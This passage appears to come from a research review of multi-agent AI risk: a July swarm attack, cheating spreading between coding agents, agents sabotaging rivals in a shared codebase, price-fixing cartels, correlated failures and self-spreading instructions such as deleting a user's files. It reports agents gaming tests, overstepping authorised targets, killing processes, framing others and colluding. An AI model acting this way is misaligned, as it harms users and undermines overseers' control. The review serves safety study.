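A single agent couldn't have done this however many tokens it had, because it would have stopped running before the information arrived. Agents working separately couldn't have done it either, because none of them would have received the information. Whether the investigators' other examples required a group is more a matter of judgement. Agents built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to exploit, and tools for forging parts of their own records, but nobody has tested how far a single agent would get with the same budget. The investigators also never saw the group get the package store to deliver its altered programs, or saw it erase evidence from earlier in an agent's record. The group probably did a good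 deal that its members couldn't have done individually, but it apparently failed at its main aim.

Anderson argues that real attacks gain more from coordination than Anthropic's search for flaws did. A flaw is often in one piece of code, so an agent examining that piece can find it without help. An attacker may have to combine several flaws in different places, and one agent can tell another exactly what to look for. A group can also take more actions before the defenders respond. The argument is plausible, but Anderson supports it with reasoning rather than an experiment.

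Speed can make an otherwise impossible task possible. OpenAI's mathematics agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. At 50 tokens a second, the rate Zarov and colleagues assume in their timings, one agent would need more than 80 years to write that much. This shows the value of running many agents, but it doesn't show whether letting them communicate helped, because OpenAI didn't report how 10,000 agents working separately would have done. The company did pass ideas from group to group, which gives some reason to think that sharing helped.

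### What developers test

Anthropic has compared groups of agents with single agents on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, for several models in a row. In February 2026, it reported that a group running on Opus 4.6 scored 86.6% and a single agent scored 83.7%. In later figures that R&D World (2026) collected from the company's documents, groups scored 88.5% against 84.3% with Opus 4.8 and 93.3% against 88.0% with Mythos 5. These gains look small partly because single agents already answer most of the questions. With Mythos 5, the group made over two fifths fewer errors than the single agent.

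Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that a team of ten agents scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, 3.1 points above the best single agent. The team worked 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens, although a team of five was 5.6 times as fast. On a test of rebuilding software from a finished program, five agents reached a score of 60% in less than half the time one agent needed. The teams cost more to run in both tests, so the results don't show what communication adds at equal computing power.

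These results all appear in the capabilities chapter. The chapters on catastrophic risks, hacking and alignment have no section on groups, and Anthropic writes that its risk assessment "begins with capability evaluations of individual models". The hacking chapter includes ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, but no group version. Anthropic published the card on 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it had little time to add one.

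When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it described a new evaluation, based on the July attack, that tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that apply to customers, and Astra never did. The test is useful because agents that stay within their task are less likely to look for a message board. But it covers only a model's tendency to misbehave, so it doesn't measure what a group of copies could achieve if they did.

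Developers could measure that by adapting Zarov and colleagues' comparison to use hacking tasks. They would give the same tasks and number of tokens to one agent, to several separate agents and to a group with a message board. Some tasks should require agents to combine what they have learned, because a test that a lone agent could pass with enough attempts would not measure the advantage that the tripwires gave the July swarm.

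## Whether agents behave worse in groups

A group of agents could behave worse than any of its members would alone, even if the group is no more capable than they are. Researchers usually test this by giving the same job to a single agent and to a group running on the same model, or by changing what an agent sees of its peers. Nearly all the evidence comes from staged tests, and in many of them the agents can't reach every goal honestly. Such tests can show how groups go wrong, but they don't reliably show how often this happens in ordinary work.

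### When nobody is responsible for safety

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, built a simulated consulting firm and a software team from copies of one model. They based the firm's ten jobs on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. In one job, a regional bank wanted to grow and raise its profit margins. An AI grader scored each proposal against ethical rules taken from the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude. With Opus 4.1, the firm's proposals were much better for business than a single agent's, but scored 0.48 lower on an ethics scale from 0 to 1. People who rated 74 of the proposals agreed that the firm's were less ethical, though they saw a smaller gap (0.38 against 0.72).

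Single agents sometimes refused a job, which earned a perfect ethics score, but refusals explain only about a fifth of the gap. In the firm, a refusal rarely stopped the work, because the agents willing to continue stopped emailing the ones that weren't. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, also tended not to consider ethics at all, while a single agent saw the whole request.

A better model seemed to help. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consulting jobs and in one of two software tasks, but stayed the same size in the other software task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for the GPT models they tested, partly because GPT-4.1 scored poorly even when working alone.

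Results from later models did not fit this pattern. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) returned to the software tasks with five Claude models. In one task, agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program is supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covers treatment for only 14, so even a perfect program would have to overspend or miss half the cases.

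The team consisted of a manager and eight coders, each of whom wrote one part of the program and couldn't message the others. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the other task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from how capable its model is, or even from how the same team does on another task.

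Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. When the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points.

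That calculation is less conclusive than it looks. Most of the drop comes from the third behaviour, whether an agent tried to fix the problem, which is close to being the result itself. The AI that labelled the transcripts also had access to the outcome of each run. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The remedies provide better evidence, because the researchers changed one thing about the team and measured what happened. Most of the changes didn't reliably help on the sepsis task:

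- Code review failed whether the reviewers were specialists, the other coders or the manager, and it still failed when they had instructions to look for safety problems.
- Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program didn't close the gap, nor did telling them to report concerns to the manager.
- A group chat helped somewhat, but only with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

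The most effective fix was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Together, these changes brought teams on all five models back to about the level of a single agent. They worked nearly as well on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, where an 8-point gap remained. Making one agent responsible worked better than making everyone responsible, as diffusion of responsibility would predict. The written requirements seem to have worked differently, probably by making each coder more cautious, since they hardly changed how often agents tested the program.

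This remedy is easy for a company that designs its own team of agents, but it wouldn't have helped in July, when nobody had designed the group.

### Learning to cheat from other agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour directly from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that correct code would always fail it. The agents were told not to write code to fit a particular test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. They could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

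These figures, which come from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, probably exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat. The teams seem to have produced their own records, and cheats are more likely to appear on problems where agents are tempted to cheat anyway. In a later experiment, Vaid chose what each record contained. The cheating rate for gpt-5.6-luna was 44% when the record had no accepted cheat and 96% when it had one. For two other OpenAI models, the rate rose from 9% to 86% and from 17% to 58%. The effect is still very large, but gpt-5.6-luna's rate without an accepted cheat in the record is much higher than 4%.

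Much of that higher starting point comes from one sentence, which told agents in teams that the system would accept code if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team members who had an empty record and never saw the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. Agents apparently took this description of the check as permission to pass it by any means.

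A teammate's cheat can show an agent how to cheat as well as suggest that cheating is allowed. Vaid tried to separate the two effects by changing only the label on the cheat. When a added line said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. So if a company catches a cheat but leaves it where other agents can read it, some of them may still cheat.

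Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the system accepted the cheat. When the record showed a cheat with no label and a teammate posted in the chat that the test was faulty and the rules forbade the shortcut, 20% of agents cheated. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

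The habit of cheating didn't pass easily through written notes either. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated 70% of the time on the next, even with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. This is mildly reassuring, because agents in a long-running swarm often take over from one another through notes.

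Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

A similar experiment found a much smaller average effect. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents into teams of three and gave each agent a different coding task with a faulty test. A scripted fourth member then said it had cheated and that everyone did, said it had reported the fault, or said nothing. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated.

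| Model | Peer says nothing | Peer reports the fault | Peer admits cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3 | 45.0 | 98.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3 | 73.3 | 90.0 |
| All models | 62.9 | 55.7 | 66.2 |

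Four of the seven models either never cheated or almost always did, so a peer could do little to change the average. GPT-5.6 Sol agents usually wrote the expected answer into their code before the peer sent its message, and none of them read it. Across the other three models, the cheating rate was 80% with a silent peer, 88% with a cheating peer and 64% with an honest one. DeepSeek accounted for most of the difference. The peer's message was also weaker than Vaid's record, because it was a short chat post about a different task, with no code to copy and no sign that anyone had approved the cheat.

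Some agents also adopted the peer's excuse. Of those that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal practice after hearing from the cheating peer, compared with 3.4% when the peer was silent. Several called it the "team norm", although the team had only just formed and only one member had spoken. Anderson found a similar justification in the records of the July attack, where an agent cited "peers doing it" in its reasoning as grounds for continuing.

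Ozer and colleagues told half the teams that a human auditor would read their chat. The share of agents that discussed their tasks, which the instructions forbade, rose from 3.2% to 6.3%, although the researchers had expected it to fall. Most of these posts pointed out that the test was faulty, so the agents may have been trying to reach the auditor. This result is more encouraging than the July attack, in which no agent told a human.

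The Claude models have not done well in every experiment. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats from a teammate's code far more often than GPT-5.5. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models to cheat and then had them work with other agents. The cheating spread even to stronger commercial models. It also affected which agents received work, because a system that assigns tasks by past scores will favour agents that cheat to raise their scores.

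It isn't clear whether agents behave worse in larger groups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) used a simple coordination game and found that interaction could create biases that the models didn't have individually. The effect of adding agents varied by model and didn't grow steadily. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly a majority opinion influences each agent in groups of 20 to 500. The influence was about the same or slightly stronger in larger groups. Both studies concern opinions and conventions, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent would break an explicit rule.

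### Conflict over a shared codebase

Agents can make each other behave worse even when they don't imitate or cooperate with one another. In a test based on something it had seen in real use, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite one program in three different languages. It ran the test 120 times for each model, with three copies of that model in each run, and watched for four hours.

With every model, agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled accounts and killed processes, and sometimes made their sabotage look like another agent's work.

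The models differed in how the fights ended. Anthropic counted a run as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed to a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. In the runs that ended in a truce, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They removed their sabotage, apologised and asked for a person to step in.

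The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended. In some runs, Mythos 5 agents locked their rivals out before later restoring their access. Agents could also reach a truce without doing what their users wanted. Several Mythos 5 groups held a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers abandoned their instructions and handed over the codebase. The agent working in Rust, a programming language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

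Anthropic describes the contests as emergent. A reader who shared Anthropic's research on LessWrong wondered whether the company had deliberately trained Mythos 5 to cooperate. This matters because a model that has learned to settle conflicts with copies of itself may do less well with another company's agents.

### One agent for each user

Most clashes between users will be milder than this. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied users whose ordinary requests compete for something they share. It compared one agent serving every user with a team of agents, one per user, that could message one another.

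In the first setting, researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers want their changes merged before a release deadline. In the third, patients need urgent appointments at a clinic that is already full. The first two rows of the table give the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic row gives the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked whoever lost their slot.

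| Shared resource | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one agent each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Release deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

The team did worse than the single agent every time. In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the team.

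Some of this involved misconduct. In the computing task, agents on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a developer that judged its agents only by total work done would encourage it. In the group bookings, an AI judge found that Opus 5 agents made unsupported claims about a person in 58% of runs, though the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones.

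But much of the damage came from disorganisation. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the special request, but often had not seen it before paying. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 bookings and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% came out right, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged. In the computing task, teams with a lead agent to set priorities always did better than the leaderless team, just as a safety lead helped in the sepsis task.

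The comparison also favours the single agent because it has every user's request from the start. Users from different companies, or who don't trust one another, often can't share an agent.

### Price-fixing

In Anthropic's pricing game, the agents' interests conflict with the public's, because sellers earn more by cooperating and their customers pay higher prices as a result. When the sellers had a private channel, one pointed out in the first round that they all had the same costs and that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

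Anthropic also counts the price-matching it saw without a private channel as collusion, but this is weaker evidence, because sellers with identical costs and goods would also charge the same price under fierce competition. A better test for collusion is how far prices stay above the competitive level.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, measured how prices changed with the number of AI sellers. The sellers ran on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 and couldn't talk to each other. Two sellers told to maximise long-run profit kept prices 22% above the competitive level. With three sellers the figure was 36%, but it fell to 11% with four and 3% with five.

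Differences between sellers also weakened collusion. Prices were only 10% above the competitive level when one of two sellers pursued immediate profit, 7% when one had less data about its rival, and 2 to 8% when one used an older kind of pricing algorithm. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that a market with many varied sellers is fairly safe from collusion as long as the agents can't communicate, but Anthropic's private channel let agents do so.

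The information an agent receives also affects how it behaves. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied agents selling identical goods, where competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that set a price every round after reading the full history of their rivals' prices kept prices high. Agents that received only a summary of their own profits, and updated their pricing plan every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. Regulators therefore can't judge a pricing agent from its model and prompt alone.

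More capable models don't reliably collude less. Andon Labs tests agents by having them run simulated businesses. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, a less powerful model. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many messages, so it had more opportunities to propose a deal.

Agents that form cartels don't always keep to them. Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in Andon Labs' simulations and then broke 11 truces, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point, Opus 5 had identified price-fixing as potentially illegal under US law.

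### Why fixing one failure can worsen another

Agents that are too trusting follow liars and copy cheats, so one remedy is to train them to resist other agents. Anthropic tried something similar with Opus 4.7, whose training partly covered business skills and resistance to hostile agents. Anderson recounts that after such training, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena.

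Anthropic left that component out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model still formed cartels, though less often than its predecessors, so Anderson's claim that the bad behaviour disappeared is slightly too generous. The model also made less money, and a post reproduced on the site Backlist listed weak resistance to hostile agents among its failings. Anthropic had removed the business training and the resistance training together, so the comparison doesn't show which one caused the misconduct.

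Resistance training might have contributed. An agent rewarded for not letting others exploit it may learn to check their claims, but it may also learn to treat them as enemies or to exploit them first. The fight over programming languages began when agents mistook ordinary interference for hostility, and more suspicious agents would probably have started fighting sooner.

Training agents to cooperate carries the opposite risk. OpenAI thinks its own subagent training helped the July group form. Anderson adds a third case, in which developers reward each agent for how much it seems to have contributed to a shared task. That could teach agents to claim credit they haven't earned or hide their methods from teammates.

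Two of Anthropic's tests show why making agents more or less trusting in general can't solve the problem. In one, an agent had to notice that one of its four sources was lying. In the other, a group had to believe a single member whose information contradicted what everyone else thought. A more suspicious agent would do better on the first test and worse on the second, since a lone honest dissenter can look like a liar. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) simulates a group in which some agents try to lure others onto the wrong routes through New York. There too, the agents that best resisted manipulation weren't the ones that completed the most journeys.

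The trade-off isn't absolute. Mythos 5 did well on both of Anthropic's tests, presumably because it was better than the other models at judging which messages to believe. But it also locked out its rivals in some of the fights over the codebase before it made peace, so judging messages well doesn't guarantee good conduct. A developer that trains a model to be harder to fool therefore has to test it again for sabotage and price-fixing, even if the training worked.

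## Whether many copies of one model fail at the same time

Most safety tests of a model produce an average, such as the share of runs in which an agent cheats. With a thousand agents at work, that average is enough to predict how many will go wrong over a year, but not how many will go wrong on the same afternoon. The timing matters because people can usually deal with failures that arrive a few at a time, but may not be able to deal with the same number at once.

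### Why the average is not enough

Suppose a company runs *N* agents, and each has a probability *p* of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is *Np*, whatever the agents have in common. How far the number strays from this depends on ρ (the Greek letter rho), the correlation between the failures of any two agents. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) defines it from the probability that both fail:

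ρ = (P(both fail) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

If the agents fail independently, ρ is 0. If they all fail together or not at all, it is 1. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a general formula for how correlated behaviour averages out in a group. For a count of failures, it becomes:

Var(*X*) = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

Here *X* is the number of agents that fail, and Var(*X*) is its variance. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures how far *X* typically lies from its average. The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent agents, and the bracket shows how much correlation multiplies it. For 1,000 agents that each fail 1% of the time, the formula gives:

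| ρ | Average number of failures | Standard deviation | Chance that an agent fails if another has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 | about 11% |
| 1 | 10 | about 100 | 100% |

If the company has enough staff to clean up after 50 failures a day, independent failures will almost never overwhelm the staff. When failures are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), no agent fails on 99 days in 100, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. Testing one agent at a time would show a 1% failure rate in both cases.

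Running more agents doesn't solve this. When ρ is 0.1, even a million agents average out their failures no better than ten independent ones would. Two Federal Reserve researchers, writing in a personal capacity, make the same point about finance in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026). They argue that a shared model exposes every institution using it to the same shock, and that monitoring can't remove this risk, so regulators should limit how much the financial system depends on any one model. Their conclusion depends on reviewers being unable to stop an irreversible action in time, which is true of some actions but not of a payment that waits for approval.

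Even ρ doesn't determine how bad the worst day will be. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proved that groups with the same error rates and the same correlation between every pair can differ in how often all their members fail at once. In the example, a ρ of 0.1 could describe either of two patterns with the same average and standard deviation of daily failures. In the first, the agents fail independently on nine days in ten, and on the tenth they either all fail or all work, so all 1,000 fail about one day in a thousand, which could stop the whole company. In the second, nothing goes wrong on most days, but about 109 agents fail on one day in eleven, too few to stop the whole company.

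### How alike the copies are

There seems to be no published estimate of ρ for serious misconduct by agents, but Anthropic has published examples of copies of a model making the same choices. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that picked the branch name "mvp-game-loop", several agents in more than one run of a writing workshop called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a swarm to have each member build something impressive, over half the agents built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can translate its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another about problems.

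Similarity between agents did more harm in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others in any one round, but everyone does better if all cooperate. The agents, which could talk to each other, settled on the same strategy and then all betrayed each other at the same time, badly reducing everyone's reward.

In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system that could handle only a limited number. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Asking often makes sense for a single agent, but it works very badly when all of them do it. People do much the same when concert tickets go on sale, so the cause was partly the incentive and not just the shared model. Anthropic suggests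 that a central forum could let agents agree on better rules, though mistakes would also spread easily through it.

Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. The July attack fits both predictions, because most of OpenAI's agents never joined the message board and most of those that did were stuck. Copies of a model can therefore behave quite differently until they run into the same difficulty.

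### A shared trigger

According to Anderson, a failure could reach many agents either because something in their environment triggers it in all of them or because it spreads from one agent to another. Agents inside an AI company often share an environment, such as a single large codebase. If something in that codebase causes one agent to misbehave, it could do the same to every agent that reads it.

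Anderson thinks companies underestimate this risk because they look mainly for a model that secretly pursues the same bad goal wherever it runs. Evidence that current models have no such goal is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a model that behaves well almost everywhere and badly in one situation. If a thousand copies enter that situation together, they could all start behaving badly at once without having planned it. The impossible questions in July were arguably such a situation. Anderson considers this kind of failure less dangerous than deliberate plotting by many agents.

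Ross and colleagues tested a shared trigger in a simulated stock market. The stock's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the agents received an imperfect estimate of it. As agents replaced more of the traders that bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The agents' similarity did no harm here because they were all roughly right about the value.

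The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high. In a market made up entirely of agents, the average gap between price and true value rose to between five and seven times what random traders alone produced. Only 42% of trades by Claude Sonnet 4.6 pushed the price in the right direction, whereas every trade had done so when the commentary was harmless.

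The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured whether they followed instructions. The comparison with random traders was also unfair, because the commentary couldn't influence them. But the harm grew with the agents' share of the market, as one would expect if they were all making the same mistake.

### Spread from agent to agent

If agents can persuade one another, they can fail together without reading the same source. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead any agent that adopts them to pass them on. To find ideas that spread well, they had a language model write candidates and then rewrite the most successful ones over many generations.

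In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers planted an idea in one of them. That agent could only send messages. When the idea was a love of whales, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote software to translate whale calls. The idea that AI should dominate people spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

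A harder test used a chain of brief meetings between two agents. After each meeting, the software erased everything except the agents' files, so an instruction survived only if the agent receiving it had written it down. Papadopoulos and colleagues still found instructions that could spread down the chain on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, including one to delete a user's files. Agents that had copied the text into the file holding their standing instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere. At the 55% rate, an instruction would keep spreading if each infected agent met just two new ones.

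The spread stopped almost completely when the researchers gave agents a one-paragraph warning about ideas that come with a request to pass them on. They then tried more than 150 new texts designed to beat the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond the first new agent. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the text. Giving agents a job to do also helped, mainly because busy agents forgot to pass the idea on.

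Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched about 700,000 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found several attempts to start such a chain but no clear success. In the most prominent attempt, seven accounts posting on a schedule wrote most of the messages. When those accounts stopped posting, nearly all the others did too.

This is good evidence that agents can learn to reject chain letters. But in the July attack, a working way into Hugging Face's servers spread across OpenAI's message board because it helped agents with their own tasks. Nobody had to ask them to pass it on, so a warning about self-spreading ideas might not have applied. The cheats that coding agents copied from their teammates' records contained no requests either. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their method mostly produces blatant instructions and could miss subtler ones.

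*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied a form that is much harder to filter. Models form accidental associations in training. For example, telling a small Qwen model to love the number 613 also makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers told the first of six agents to love a number like this, then had each agent talk to the next. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal. The first agent still named the lion about 20 times as often as it did after conversations about random numbers, and the sixth agent about twice as often.

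Such a message contains no harmful content for a filter to detect, and its effect doesn't depend on exact wording. But the effect is weak, and by the sixth agent it was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested. When Weckbecker and colleagues used numbers associated with true or false answers to questions about common misconceptions, the average difference in accuracy was 0.4 percentage points by the third agent in the chain. The associations are specific to each model, so a number linked to lions in one model may have no link to them in another.

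How far something spreads depends on which agents each agent can contact. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' study, ideas spread much less when the infected agent could contact only one other. *ValueFlow* (2026) identifies central coordinators as high-risk points, which is worrying given how much work the main coordinator handed out in July. Replacing the agents may not end an outbreak, because agents can leave misaligned goals in memory for their successors, according to *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026). Some goals still got through in ordinary files after researchers removed the memory.

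### Whether other agents notice the mistake

A group could contain a shared failure if its members caught one another's errors. This depends on whom they believe.

In its test with one lying scout, Anthropic compared each model with two simple rules. One averaged all the reports, and the other ignored a source once two others had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second rule. Better judgement makes a lie less likely to fool an agent, but the copies are still just as alike, so a lie that fools one will probably fool most of the others that read it.

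With every model except Mythos 5, groups of agents usually missed the decisive facts that only one agent knew. A swarm might similarly overlook the one member that has noticed a shared mistake.

Agreement among copies is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent agents. Suppose two agents are each wrong 10% of the time, and one checks the other's answer. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5%. Anthropic found that its models understood in the abstract that consensus is not proof, but didn't act on this unless prompted. It also notes that people have institutions for deciding whom to trust, such as courts that protect a lone witness, and that agents have no equivalent yet.

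### Whether mixing models helps

One remedy is to use several different models. How much this helps depends on how often models from different developers fail together. Researchers have measured this mostly on exam questions.

Chen tested 15 models from nine makers on a mix of maths, science and general knowledge. The correlation between errors was 0.53 for models from the same maker and 0.46 for models from different makers. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. In a larger comparison, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of maths problems, more than twice the share that the correlations between pairs would predict. Mixed groups still did better than single-model groups of similar quality.

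If all copies of one model fail together, the standard deviation for the 1,000 agents is about 100. Dividing the agents equally among four models would halve it to 50 if the models failed independently. With Chen's correlation of 0.46 between makers, it would fall only to about 77.

Programming studies also show a partial benefit from combining versions or models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Ron and colleagues, who found that a majority vote among three versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites Nogueira and colleagues, who found that combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if the models failed independently.

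Some of the more alarming figures may overstate how similarly models fail. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. Correlations also vary by task. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), the correlation between Claude and GPT scores was −0.45 on a task about molecules and 0.38 on a route-planning task. A company therefore has to measure correlation on the job it wants done. It can't rely on counting suppliers, because *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different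 providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

Diversity may also shrink as models improve. Ross and colleagues compared the trading decisions of seven models and found that pairs of more capable models made more similar decisions, while sharing a maker made no significant difference. Seven models are too few to settle this, but as the researchers point out, each company has an incentive to use the best model available, even if everyone would be safer with a wider mix.

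None of these studies measures misconduct, which may vary more between makers. In the coding test with faulty checks, the Claude models never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, so the agents in a mixed team could not all have cheated. But models from both companies took forbidden actions in the UK institute's hacking challenges. Mixing models should help most with faults specific to one model, such as the link between 613 and lions, and least with false information that every agent reads. Ross and colleagues' analysis shows that adding model families does not change the part of the correlation that comes from such shared information.

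Monitoring is probably the best place to start. Anderson argues that a swarm's monitor should come from a different model family than its agents, so that whatever compromises the agents is less likely to compromise the monitor too. Some checks don't need a language model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 portfolio-building agents and warns that running them all on one model could turn apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". It suggests using several models alongside conventional optimisation software, whose errors don't depend on those models.

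Running the working agents on a mix of models has a drawback even when the models fail independently. If 1,000 agents are split evenly among four models that each fail on 1% of days, the chance that all the agents fail on the same day is almost zero, compared with 1% if they all used one model. However, the chance that at least 250 fail rises from 1% to about 4%. Mixing models is worthwhile for a company that can cope with losing a quarter of its agents for a day, but it makes things worse if a few agents are enough to do the damage.

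## How much damage a single release could do

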